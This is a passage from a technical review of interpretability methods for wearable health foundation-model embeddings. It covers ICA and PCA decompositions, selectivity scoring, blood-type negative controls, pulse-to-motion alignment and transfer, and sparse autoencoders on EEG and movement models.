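Many other choices of $Z$ and $S$ rebuild $H$ equally well, so the quality of the fit can't identify the right components. Apple used 256 components for 256 dimensions, so any invertible matrix $A$ gives a perfect reconstruction, with $Z = HA$ and $S^\top = A^{-1}$. Choosing one set of components requires an extra assumption, and the three methods that Katuwal and colleagues compared make different ones.

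### What each method assumes

Principal component analysis (PCA) treats the directions in which people differ most as the most important. The first component is the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Each later component is perpendicular to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. PCA also shows how far an embedding can be compressed. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), which describes Google's SensorFM, found that 150 to 200 dimensions held nearly all the variance in the embeddings of its larger models. But variance is a poor guide to medical importance, because a disease that affects one person in 500 adds almost nothing to the total variance, even if it affects those people strongly.

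Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the activations are statistically independent, which is a stricter condition than being uncorrelated. For example, two hidden causes might each be +1 or −1 with equal chance, like separate coin tosses. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so PCA cannot distinguish the original causes from these mixtures. But the sum and difference are not independent, because whenever the sum is 2 or −2, the difference must be 0. ICA can use this dependence to recover the original causes. It could not recover them if they followed bell curves with equal spread, because such data looks the same under every rotation.

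ICA assumes that components are independent, which is doubtful in medicine. Age, weight and high blood pressure are correlated, so ICA components cannot match all three exactly. ICA has to divide the variation they share, and the resulting components may not match any clinical concept.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) assumes that an embedding is a sum of parts, with no subtraction, so every entry in $Z$ and $S$ must be zero or greater. This works well for data such as images of faces, which can be built up from eyes, noses and mouths. Apple's embeddings are centred around zero and contain many negative numbers, which a sum of non-negative parts cannot reproduce. Katuwal and colleagues suggest this is why NMF generally did worse than the other two methods in their prediction tests.

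### Scoring what a component means

To find out what each component was associated with, the researchers rescaled its activations to a standard deviation of one, then compared them in people with and without each of 23 attributes. These were eight groups of health conditions, eight markers of sex, age and body mass index (BMI), and seven blood types.

The comparison used the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far activations must move, on average, to turn one group's distribution into the other's:

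$$W_1 = \int \lvert F_1(z) - F_0(z) \rvert \, dz .$$

Here $F_1(z)$ and $F_0(z)$ are the shares of people with and without the attribute whose activation is at most $z$. For groups of equal size, the distance can be calculated by sorting the activations in each group, pairing them by rank and averaging the gaps. If three people with a condition have activations of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 and three people without it have −0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, the gaps are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and the distance is 0.8. The distance also responds to differences in spread or shape. If a component varied more in people with a condition but had the same average in both groups, a comparison of means would miss the difference.

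Repeating this for every attribute gives each component a profile $w$ of distances. Katuwal and colleagues wanted components whose profile has a few large values and many small ones, so they combined two measures in a selectivity index:

$$\text{SI} = \text{Hoyer}(w) \times \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad \text{Hoyer}(w) = \frac{\sqrt{T} - \lVert w \rVert_1 / \lVert w \rVert_2}{\sqrt{T} - 1}.$$

$T$ is the number of attributes in the profile, $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the distances (the L1 norm), and $\lVert w \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Hoyer sparsity ranges from 0, when all the distances are equal, to 1, when only one differs from zero. The L1 norm accounts for the size of the associations.

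| Profile over four attributes | Hoyer sparsity | L1 norm | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.008, 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The third profile has the same shape as the first, but all its distances are a hundred times smaller. The two would score the same on sparsity alone, although the third is probably noise.

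The index also penalises some components that a doctor would easily understand. A component that followed BMI closely would differ between people inside and outside several of the four weight categories, which would lower its sparsity. One that captured general ageing of the arteries might respond about equally to many conditions and score close to zero. A high index therefore identifies a component that responds selectively to attributes on the chosen list, and a different list could change the ranking.

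### What the components went with

Katuwal and colleagues focused on the ICA components, which had the sparsest profiles. In both the pulse and the accelerometer transformer, most component-attribute pairs had a distance near zero, and a few components stood out for particular attributes. The pattern was much more diffuse for the raw coordinates. This contrast is evidence that the decomposition helps, because ICA was fitted without health labels and so its components could not have been tuned to match them.

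The table sets these patterns beside the AUC of a linear classifier that used a person's whole embedding, averaged over the encoders.

| Target group | AUC | Pattern among the components |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 0.76 | One component, S7, peaks here |
| Cardiac | 0.80 | Shares components with arrhythmia and vascular |
| Arrhythmia | 0.75 | Shares components with cardiac and vascular |
| Vascular | 0.83 | Shares components with cardiac and arrhythmia |
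| Mental health | 0.81 | Weaker match between pulse and movement |
| Kidney, liver and urinary | 0.72 | Weaker match between pulse and movement |
| Seven blood types | 0.51 to 0.59 | Low selectivity throughout |

S7 had the strongest association of any accelerometer component. Katuwal and colleagues consider this consistent with sleep patterns directly affecting movement. However, the "sleep" label covers people who report sleep apnoea or take sleeping pills, so S7 distinguishes between types of people and does not detect whether someone is asleep. Sleep apnoea disturbs breathing and often accompanies a high body weight, and either could affect the recordings. In the pulse model, S7 did not overlap with other health conditions, but this does not rule out an influence of weight, which was in a separate group of targets.

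The researchers attribute the shared heart components to common cardiovascular physiology. Overlapping diagnoses may be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Many people with one heart or vascular condition also have another, so a component linked to only one condition would show up for all three groups.

The result for mental health is the most instructive, because the AUC of 0.81 is higher than the 0.76 for sleep, which has a clear component. A condition can be easy to predict without having a component of its own. Suppose the activations are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, and let $d_j$ be the difference in average activation between people with and without the condition on component $j$, in standard deviations. The best linear classifier then has an AUC of

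$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\textstyle\sum_j d_j^2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.81 requires the squared differences to add up to about 1.54. One component with a difference of 1.24 would be enough, and so would 256 components with differences of 0.08 each. On a plot of components against conditions, the first case would be obvious and the second would look blank. Information about mental health may well be spread out in this way, and then no list of selective components would reveal what a mental-health predictor depends on.

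Selectivity was highest for age over 60 and for being underweight. The age results also bear on the linear hypothesis. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 for ages 18 to 39, 0.94 for ages 40 to 59, and 0.99 for ages 60 and over. A score that rose with age would rank the middle group above younger people but below older ones, so it could reach 0.94 for that group only if about 94% of the people outside it were younger (or older, for a score that fell with age). Unless the sample was that lopsided, the embeddings must contain a direction in which middle-aged people differ from both other groups. Age then follows a curve through the embedding space, and no single component can represent all of it.

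### What blood type can rule out

A negative control is a target that the signal should not reveal, so a strong result for it exposes a fault in the method. Katuwal and colleagues chose blood type as the control because the molecules that define it cannot directly change the pulse wave or a person's movements. Selectivity for blood type was uniformly low in both sensors.

The blood type control is good evidence against several technical errors. If the scoring method found associations with any label, it would have found them with blood type. The control is especially useful for detecting leakage between training and test data. Blood type stays the same for life, so a classifier that recognised people from its training data would have predicted it very well.

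The classifier's AUCs for all seven blood types were above 0.5, though, and the AUC for O-positive, the most common type, was 0.58. If about 40% of people are O-positive, a score that high would be within ordinary chance variation only if fewer than about 200 of the 6,000 evaluated people had entered their blood type. Ancestry could explain some of the excess. According to Red Cross figures reported by Axios (2024), 53% of Latino, 47% of Black, 39% of Asian and 37% of white Americans are O-positive. Ancestry is also related to skin tone, which can affect an optical sensor. In a population that is 75% white, 10% Latino, 8% Black and 7% Asian, predicting O-positive blood from ancestry alone would give an AUC of about 0.54.

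Blood type is also somewhat related to health, so a small signal would not prove an error. Li and Schooling (2020), in *A phenome-wide association study of ABO blood groups*, found that a genetic marker for group O was associated with lower cholesterol and fewer circulatory diseases, especially deep vein thrombosis.

### What blood type cannot rule out

Blood type is a much weaker control for confounding, in which a component follows age or smoking and only appears to follow a disease. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, write that a control for confounding must have no causal link to the factor under study and must share the confounders of the outcome of interest. Blood type roughly meets the first condition but largely fails the second.

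*ABO and RhD blood group antigen frequencies in patients and blood donors* (Allen, Bakhtary and colleagues, 2026) analysed 467,748 patients at five Californian medical centres. About 47% of patients aged 18 to 45 were group O, compared with 43% of those over 75. The frequency of each ABO group differed by less than one percentage point between men and women. These counts imply that a model given only an adult's age group (18 to 45, 46 to 75, or over 75) would identify group O with an AUC of 0.51. An encoder that had learned only age could therefore appear to predict heart disease and still pass the blood-type test.

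Habits can also confound these tests. Abbaspourazad and colleagues found that Apple's 2023 pulse embeddings predicted frequent drinking with an AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.623 for demographics and heart rate. A component that reflected drinking might appear linked to depression, and testing it against blood type would not reveal the confounding.

Hearing loss would be a more demanding control, because it becomes much more common with age but has no obvious effect on the pulse wave. It is an imperfect control too, since smoking and vascular disease may contribute to it. In the 2023 study, the pulse embeddings predicted hearing loss with an AUC of 0.733, slightly above the 0.72 that Katuwal and colleagues report for kidney, liver and urinary conditions. Demographics and heart rate alone gave 0.729, so an AUC in this range can come almost entirely from facts such as age. Katuwal and colleagues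 address this separately, by comparing their prediction of each condition with one based on age, sex and BMI.

Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls* points out that two biases in opposite directions may cancel, so the control shows no sign of either.

### Small groups

The Wasserstein distance has a known flaw that Katuwal and colleagues acknowledge. It can never be negative, so random differences between two groups always push it above zero, and they do so more when a group is small. If both groups come from the same bell curve, the expected distance is about

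$$1.3\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the group sizes. Among 6,000 people, about 2,400 might be O-positive, which gives an expected distance of 0.03. According to Allen and colleagues, 1.7% of American blood donors are B-negative. That would be about 100 people here, and the expected distance would be 0.13, roughly four times as large, without any real association. This inflation makes the blood-type result more convincing, because several of the types are rare and their selectivity was low all the same.

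As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. For random groups, $d$ averages zero whatever the group sizes. Age over 60 and being underweight remained the dominant targets.

This removes only part of the inflation, although the paper states that it removes all of it. The repeat used the absolute value of $d$, which also averages above zero by chance. For 100 people compared with 5,900, random differences would produce an average absolute $d$ of about 0.08, so the check lowers the average expected by chance by only around 40%. It also doesn't allow for the number of comparisons. With 256 components, the largest absolute $d$ for such a small group would be around 0.3 by chance. Shuffling the labels many times and recalculating every profile would measure these effects directly.

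The inflation is unlikely to explain the main findings. A classifier identified underweight people with an AUC of 0.95, and small groups make an AUC less precise but do not systematically raise it. Modest associations with rare attributes deserve more caution.

### From an association to an interpretation

Averaging each person's recordings hides changes over time, but with PCA and ICA, researchers could recover this detail by applying the existing components to individual minutes. Both methods calculate activations as weighted sums, so the activation of an average embedding equals the average of the single-minute activations. Researchers could then see when S7 rises. If it rose mainly at night, or together with changes in breathing, they would learn far more about its meaning than they can from its link to a questionnaire answer.

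Katuwal and colleagues leave the detailed interpretation of individual components to future work. They call the components "symbols", but stress that this is a working term for directions with selective health associations. They also list analysing components in different subpopulations as an open problem. For S7, this could mean comparing people with and without sleep apnoea who have the same weight, age and sex.

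Apple's classifiers show that many health labels can be predicted from the embeddings. It is less certain that the ICA components match directions the encoder itself uses, because ICA would return 256 components from almost any data. Fitting ICA separately on two halves of the 24,000 people would show which components are stable.

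## Whether models trained separately on pulse and motion learn the same structure

A component is more convincing if a second model, trained separately on a different signal, also contains it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of the world. One reason is that different kinds of data can have a common source, as when a photograph and its caption derive from the same scene. Larger models trained on more tasks also have fewer ways to do well at all of them, so they should become more alike. Pulse and wrist movement come from the same body, so encoders trained separately on each signal might learn similar descriptions of it.

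Huh and colleagues add that different sensors may capture different information, which limits how far models can converge. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour. Models trained separately on accelerometer and pulse data can likewise converge only on what both sensors record.

If the pulse and motion models learned the same structure, the motion model would be easier to interpret, because physicians know more about the pulse wave than about the acceleration of a still wrist. For example, if a motion component corresponded to a pulse component that tracked arterial stiffness, researchers could use arterial stiffness to explain both. Katuwal and colleagues call this "interpretability transfer" and list it as a future direction. The two components would have to be high in the same people and for the same reason, which can be untrue even when the two models predict equally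 well.

### Matching components one to one

Katuwal and colleagues aligned the components of Apple's two pulse encoders and its motion encoder, again fitting on 24,000 people and evaluating on the other 6,000.

Their first method pairs each component with one in the other model. They calculated the correlation across people between each pulse component's activations and each motion component's. The Hungarian algorithm then found the set of pairs with the largest total correlation, ignoring sign. Suppose pulse component A correlates at 0.8 with motion component C and 0.7 with D, while B correlates at 0.6 with C and 0.1 with D. The algorithm pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.3, because pairing A with C would leave B with D, for a total of 0.9. When a matched pair correlated negatively, the researchers flipped the sign of one component.

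This method pairs every component with one in the other model, even if no good match exists. In the hardest comparison, between the convolutional pulse encoder and the accelerometer transformer, the ten best pairs of raw coordinates had a correlation of about 0.56. The top ICA pairs were more strongly correlated, but the correlations fell quickly further down the ranking. Judging by the area under the ranked curve, the average correlation over all pairs was 0.21 for ICA, 0.32 for raw coordinates and 0.39 for non-negative factorisation. A correlation of 0.21 corresponds to about 4% shared variance, so a typical independent component has at best a weak counterpart in the other model.

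### Aligning whole embeddings

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) drops the one-to-one requirement. It looks for a weighted sum of pulse components and a weighted sum of motion components that agree as closely as possible across people. If $a$ and $b$ are the two sets of weights, it maximises

$$\frac{a^\top \Sigma_{pm}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_{pp}\, a}\;\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma_{mm}\, b}},$$

where $\Sigma_{pm}$ holds the covariances between pulse and motion components, and $\Sigma_{pp}$ and $\Sigma_{mm}$ hold those within each model. It then finds a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

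The top pairs had correlations of about 0.99 whichever decomposition the researchers started from. ICA and PCA must give the same correlations, because each method rewrites the same 256 numbers in a different basis, and changing the basis doesn't affect the correlations CCA finds.

Ordinary CCA gives nearly every component some weight in every sum, which makes the sums hard to interpret. Sparse CCA adds a penalty, $\lambda$ times the total absolute value of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. Values of $\lambda$ up to 0.02 preserved more than 95% of the alignment, but alignment fell substantially above 0.04.

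High canonical correlations show that both models linearly encode some of the same information about people, but the geometry of their embeddings may still differ. If age accounted for half of the variance in the pulse embeddings and 1% in the motion embeddings, the correlation could still be 0.99, because canonical correlation analysis rescales every direction to the same variance.

A rotation is a stricter test because it preserves lengths and angles. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, applied it to language and vision models. For each word, they found the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on some words and tested it on others. Between language models, the rotated directions had 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. This is better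 evidence of shared geometry than a canonical correlation, although the models are very different from those trained on wearable data.

### Moving a classifier between models

Katuwal and colleagues' main experiment tests whether the alignment carries health information. They train a classifier on the aligned components of one encoder, for example to recognise people who report heart disease. They then freeze the classifier and apply it to the aligned components of another encoder, testing it on people whose data was not used to fit either the alignment or the classifier. The three encoders give six pairs of source and target.

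Without alignment, a classifier trained on one model's embeddings and applied to the other's had an AUC of about 0.50, as expected, since coordinate 17 in one model need not correspond to coordinate 17 in the other. With the best alignments, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.83 for the eight groups of health conditions and about 0.56 for blood type, the study's negative control. The paper reports a range of 0.88 to 1.00 for sex, age and BMI, but in its detailed results the AUC for the overweight group is at most 0.76.

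The researchers summarise these results as retention, the AUC after transfer divided by the AUC within a single model. Retention was above 95% according to the abstract, and averaged 98.7% for health conditions. Transfer worked about equally well in both directions, with an average difference in AUC of 0.009. The AUCs in the two directions also had a correlation of 0.995, but this is less informative. They would correlate strongly even if transfer were noticeably worse in one direction, because some targets, such as sex, are easy to predict and others, such as blood type, are nearly impossible.

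### Which components retained over 95%

The headline retention figure comes from PCA combined with lightly penalised CCA. Katuwal and colleagues based their interpretations on the ICA components, which transferred less well. The table shows average AUCs over the six combinations, with retention in brackets.

| Target | Within one model | PCA, sparse CCA (λ = 0.0001) | ICA, ordinary CCA | ICA, one-to-one |
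|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac | 0.80 | 0.78 (98%) | 0.69 (87%) | 0.68 (86%) |
| Vascular | 0.83 | 0.78 (94%) | 0.73 (87%) | 0.74 (89%) |
| Mental health | 0.81 | 0.80 (99%) | 0.71 (88%) | 0.69 (85%) |
| Sleep | 0.76 | 0.75 (99%) | 0.66 (88%) | 0.68 (90%) |
| Kidney, liver and urinary | 0.72 | 0.71 (99%) | 0.64 (90%) | 0.63 (89%) |
| Sex | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) | 0.81 (82%) | 0.83 (84%) |
| Blood type B-negative | 0.51 | 0.46 (98%) | 0.47 (100%) | 0.50 (105%) |

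With ordinary CCA, the independent components retained 87% to 90% for health conditions. Even that sounds better than it is, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. A useless classifier would "retain" 63% for cardiac conditions and 69% for the kidney group. A fairer measure is the share of performance above chance. For cardiac conditions with ICA, this is

$$\frac{0.69 - 0.50}{0.80 - 0.50} \approx 63\%.$$

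The flaw is clearest for blood type, where the B-negative classifier retained 100% of its performance with an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The PCA result is much more convincing, since 93% of the above-chance performance for cardiac conditions remains.

The averages may also overstate transfer between sensors, because two of the six combinations are between the two pulse encoders. If those two retained 100%, the four combinations between different sensors would average about 80%, compared with 87% for all six. For PCA, the four would average 97%, compared with 98% for all six.

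It is unclear why a light penalty helps PCA so much. With ordinary CCA, PCA did no better than ICA, at 0.68 for cardiac conditions. One possible explanation is that ordinary CCA keeps all 256 aligned directions, including those on which the two models are barely correlated. A classifier may rely on these directions in the first model and then receive mostly noise from the second. The penalty could reduce the influence of these directions, but it did not help ICA, so this is at most part of the explanation.

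One-to-one matching matters most for interpretation because it is the only method that preserves individual components. Classifiers for health conditions transferred to another model this way had an average AUC of 0.68 with independent components and 0.67 with raw coordinates. Splitting the embeddings into more readable components therefore barely improved one-to-one transfer. The study shows readable components and nearly lossless transfer, but in different settings.

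### Whether matched components have the same meaning

Katuwal and colleagues also compared the health associations of matched components in the pulse and accelerometer transformers. For each matched pair, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two components' Wasserstein distances for the 23 attributes. The median similarity was 0.84 for raw coordinates and 0.89 for independent components, and 91% of the independent-component pairs were above 0.8.

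These figures need a baseline, because two profiles of positive distances always point in broadly similar directions. Take two components with no real association with any attribute. All their distances are noise, with some average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the expected cosine is roughly

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}.$$

For random groups drawn from the same bell curve, $s$ is about 0.35 times $m$, which gives a cosine of about 0.89. Rare attributes inflate the distances in both profiles alike, so they don't lower this value. Real components do have associations, and two with strong but different associations would score lower. But a median of 0.89 is still weak evidence that matched components mean the same thing.

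The study's PCA results support this doubt. Matched principal components had profile similarities of 0.90 to 0.91 for every pair of encoders. Yet classifiers moved across one-to-one matches of principal components reached an AUC of only 0.55 for cardiac conditions and 0.57 for sex. The profiles don't capture the direction of a difference or which individuals produce it, so two components can both separate older people from younger ones and still differ in almost every other way.

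### The missing shuffled pairs

Shuffling the pairs would provide the missing baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) randomly re-pairs the two models' items many times, recalculates the similarity each time, and counts only what exceeds these chance scores. It shows that the chance level of many measures grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples. After this correction, the apparent convergence of vision and language models largely disappeared on measures that compare whole embeddings, but the models still agreed about which items are close neighbours.

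Katuwal and colleagues report no shuffled-pair baseline, though other studies have used similar checks. Murphy and Brostow report a similarity of 0.78 between language models from different families, compared with 0.002 after the words were shuffled. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) uses calibrated scores to compare 14 models of brain-wave recordings.

The lack of a shuffled baseline matters most for the profile similarities, because such a baseline might be close to the reported values. It matters little for the canonical correlations, which the researchers measured on new people. If pulse and motion were unrelated, correlations among these 6,000 people would typically stay within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.99 cannot be chance. It also doesn't undermine the transfer AUCs, since an alignment fitted on shuffled pairs should give about 0.5.

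A baseline would also help explain how many people an alignment needs. Katuwal and colleagues found that retention exceeded 95% for all eight groups of health conditions once they had about 7,500 paired people, and rose little after that. They take this plateau as a sign that the relation between the models is simple. But fitting any linear map between two 256-dimensional embeddings requires a few thousand people. For unrelated data with $d$ dimensions in each model and $n$ people, the largest canonical correlation that CCA finds by chance in its own fitting data is about

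$$2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}\left(1 - \frac{d}{n}\right)}.$$

With 256 dimensions, this is 0.62 for 2,400 people, 0.36 for 7,500 and 0.21 for 24,000. Small samples therefore produce many false correspondences, and adding people removes them. The plateau may reflect the size of the embeddings as much as the simplicity of the physiology.

### Broad agreement and fine detail

Two models may agree about broad types of people without agreeing about individuals. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found this pattern for images and text. They measured how much an image model's ten nearest neighbours for an item overlapped with a language model's. The overlap was 13.5% among 1,024 items but 0.8% among 15 million. With few candidates, both models might match a car to any other car, whereas with many, the image model might choose a car in the same pose and the language model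 one of the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept much more of their agreement as the number of items grew.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found a different limit to agreement between models. After calibration, models increasingly agreed about which items are related, both among close neighbours and across the whole data set, but agreed much less about the distances between them. Both studies suggest that partial agreement is common and that its extent depends on how strict the test is.

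In a strict retrieval test on wearable data, Abbaspourazad and colleagues at Apple had earlier rotated and scaled the embeddings of a separately trained motion encoder to fit the pulse embeddings. The correct minute of pulse data ranked first in only 0.18% of cases, but its average rank among about 19,000 candidates was 2,809, compared with 9,552 by chance. If the alignment had been good enough to identify the wearer but not the minute, the correct minute would have ranked about 10th on average, because each person had about 19 minutes of data. The encoders therefore shared enough structure to put the correct minute in the top 15% on average, but not enough to identify the minute or even the person.

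The test is not directly comparable with the later one because it used encoders trained by masking, which suits accelerometer data poorly, and CCA, which allows more flexible maps than rotation and scaling. Katuwal and colleagues also compared averages rather than single minutes, so their high correlations may mostly reflect stable traits such as sex, age, build and usual heart rate.

### Shared physiology or shared participants

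The two sensors are also not fully independent. Both pick up the heartbeat during the same still minutes, so some of the agreement between the models comes from measuring the same beats twice. That agreement reflects real physiology, but it is weak evidence about whether a model of ordinary movement, such as walking, would learn the same structure as a pulse model.

All three encoders also learned from the same people. Suppose that heavier participants in this group also tend to smoke. Two of the encoders might then each merge weight and smoking into one direction, and those directions would align well even though the link reflects this group of participants rather than how the body works. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar point about the convergence hypothesis in general, that methods based on covariance can't determine which of several things that occur together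 a representation is about.

Katuwal and colleagues acknowledge that shared participants may explain part of the alignment, and offer three arguments against a purely demographic explanation.

Blood type gave no signal, although the models share a population. This is weak evidence because blood type is a poor control for confounding by age and sex.

In the best setting, retention was 98% for cardiac conditions and 99% for the kidney group. The paper describes transfer as strong for cardiovascular conditions and weak for the kidney group, but the transferred AUCs differ because kidney, liver and urinary conditions are harder to predict within each model, so the difference is not evidence about the alignment.

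The third argument is the strongest. For every group of conditions, the transferred classifier did better than a model given only age, sex and BMI, so those three traits can't explain the whole result. Other traits that both sensors may detect, such as smoking or fitness, could still help explain it.

Models trained on both signals together can't show whether separately trained models learn the same structure. *CardioState-JEPA* (Shafiq, Pham and colleagues, 2026) treats the ECG, the pulse wave and heart sounds as delayed views of one hidden state of the heart. It trains a shared encoder on paired recordings to predict one signal's embedding from another, with a learned delay because the pulse reaches the skin after the heart's electrical signal. The encoder outperformed earlier pulse models on most tasks, which suggests that the signals contain useful information about each other. But the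 training rewards agreement between the signals, and separate models might not converge without that reward.

For a better test, researchers could train the pulse encoder on one population and the motion encoder on another with a different mix of ages, illnesses and habits, then fit the alignment on paired recordings from a third group. If cardiac transfer stayed near 0.78, the shared structure would not depend on having trained both models on the same people. A large drop would suggest that the original alignment had relied on patterns specific to Apple's participants. Even if transfer stayed high, the alignment could still rely on links that exist in almost every population, such as the one between age and heart disease.

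Apple could address those links with its existing data by pairing each person's pulse embedding with the motion embedding of someone else of the same sex and about the same age and BMI. An alignment fitted on these mismatched pairs could learn only what such people have in common. If it transferred classifiers almost as well as the original alignment, the models would share little beyond those three traits and whatever correlates with them.

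## Sparse autoencoders and tests that change the embedding

In their standard form, linear methods such as ICA split an embedding of 256 numbers into at most 256 components. If an encoder represents more than 256 features in overlapping directions, some components must mix features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find a larger set of features, on the assumption that only a few are active at once. Researchers developed SAEs mainly for language models and have recently applied them to models of brain and heart signals. Some of these studies also altered features and measured how predictions changed, which Apple's analysis of its wearable encoders did not do.

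### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE first computes one reading for every feature in a large dictionary, for example 2,048 features for an embedding of 256 numbers. It keeps the $k$ largest readings, say 32, and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies each remaining activation by that feature's direction and adds the results to rebuild the embedding:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{in}} h + c), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\, z + b.$$

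Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants to make the reconstruction error small:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 .$$

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes another version that, instead of fixing $k$, adds a penalty of $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ to the loss. The penalty encourages zeros but does not guarantee a particular number of them. Neither version uses labels.

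In Shi and colleagues' example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, a limit of one active feature keeps only the largest reading, which gives the correct feature and strength, so the reconstruction is exact. Standard ICA can return only two components from two-number embeddings, so it cannot find all three features.

The method fails when features are active together. If the first feature has strength 2 and the second has strength 1, the readings become 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE then gives the first feature a strength of 1.5 instead of 2 and misses the second, with a squared error of 0.75. Allowing two active features would not help, because the second reading is zero. An SAE can therefore find more than a linear method if the encoder's features are rarely active together, but may do worse if they often are.

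For this reason, Apple's averaged embeddings are a poor input for an SAE. If a feature for irregular rhythm had a strength of 2 during only 7 of 140 minutes, its average would be 0.1, and the top-$k$ step would probably discard it in favour of features that are always present. It would be better to fit the SAE to embeddings of single minutes and then summarise each person's activations, for instance by taking the maximum.

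### First uses on movement and pulse models

No one appears to have published results from an SAE on the embeddings of a wrist pulse or wrist accelerometer model. The closest study is *FoGConcept* (2026), which examined freezing of gait, a sudden inability to step that affects people with Parkinson's disease. Its model takes accelerometer and gyroscope data from both feet, sampled 100 times a second, and was trained to fill in a hidden 30% of the readings. Of the SAE's features, 284 were active often enough to study, but only 38 had an effect above the study's threshold when the researchers altered them. The study describes nine movement concepts, including the start of a freeze, trembling in place, shuffling and turning.

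The drop from 284 features to 38 suggests that a feature can be active without influencing the model much. It is less clear how far the result applies to wristwatches, because sensors on both feet record each step directly, whereas Apple's accelerometer encoder uses data from minutes when the wrist is nearly still.

*ST-SAE*, a GitHub repository by the user JayDuan123, contains code that fits an SAE to frozen PaPaGei embeddings of pulse recordings, with dictionaries of 1,024 to 8,192 features. The training loss favours features that change smoothly over time and remain stable when the recording is slightly distorted. The repository includes comparisons with ICA and other linear methods, but no results.

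*Reduction of motion artifacts from photoplethysmography signals using learned convolutional sparse coding* (2025) applies a related idea to the pulse wave itself, describing it as a few recurring shapes placed at particular times, which helps to remove noise. This method decomposes the signal, so it doesn't show what a foundation model has learned from it. The best evidence on SAEs for body signals therefore comes from models of the brain and of the heart's electrical activity, and it applies to wearables only indirectly.

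### Why altering a component is stronger evidence

A component that is high in people with heart disease may contribute to a heart-disease score, or it may only accompany another component that does. To tell these apart, a researcher can change one component's activation, leave the others as they were, and calculate the prediction again. If component $j$ has direction $d_j$ and its activation changes from $z_j$ to $z_j'$, the embedding becomes $h' = h + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$. The output of a linear probe with weights $w$ then changes by

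$$\Delta \hat{y} = (w \cdot d_j)\,(z_j' - z_j),$$

which is the probe's weight on the component times the change in activation.

Suppose components A and B are both high in people with atrial fibrillation. A responds to irregular beats and B to restless sleep. The table shows what happens to three probes when each component falls from 2 to 0.5, a change of −1.5.

| Probe | Weight on A | Change from lowering A | Weight on B | Change from lowering B |
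|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.8 | −1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart failure | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Sleep apnoea | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.6 | −0.90 |

A chart of associations would link both components to atrial fibrillation, but only A affects that prediction. Lowering A also has a large effect on the heart-failure score, so it would be wrong to call A an atrial-fibrillation component. A researcher who measured only the atrial-fibrillation score would miss the effect on heart failure.

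With a linear probe, anyone who has the weights can calculate these changes without an experiment. Apple's classifiers for health conditions were linear, so its researchers could work out how much S7, the component they linked to sleep, contributes to each score. An experiment adds more when the altered features feed into further layers, because those layers are nonlinear. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* found that changing features inside a model of hospital records had measurable effects downstream.

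An altered embedding may be unlike any that a real recording would produce, in which case the model's response to it may mean little. And if lowering a component lowers a heart-disease score, the score depends on that component, but the component need not reflect a cause of heart disease. Researchers can also alter the input instead, to find out what a feature responds to rather than what it influences. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) does this by applying controlled changes to brain recordings.

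### Three models of brain recordings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) studied three foundation models of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

| Encoder | Numbers per embedding | Layers | Self-supervised training | Hours of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
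| SleepFM | 128 | 3 | Matching brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals | 585,000 |
| REVE | 512 | 22 | Filling in hidden signal | 60,000 |
| LaBraM | 200 | 12 | Predicting the frequency content of hidden signal | 2,500 |

The team then retrained all three models to distinguish normal from abnormal EEGs, so the features partly reflect doctors' labels. The recordings came from 3,036 people, 30% of whom had abnormal EEGs. About a tenth of the people were in the test set.

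For each layer, the team fitted SAEs of several sizes. They most often used eight times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, with 64 features active for each second of signal. To check that the SAEs preserved the information the models use, the team replaced a layer's embeddings with the SAE's reconstructions. The AUC for detecting abnormal EEGs fell by at most 0.017 for any layer.

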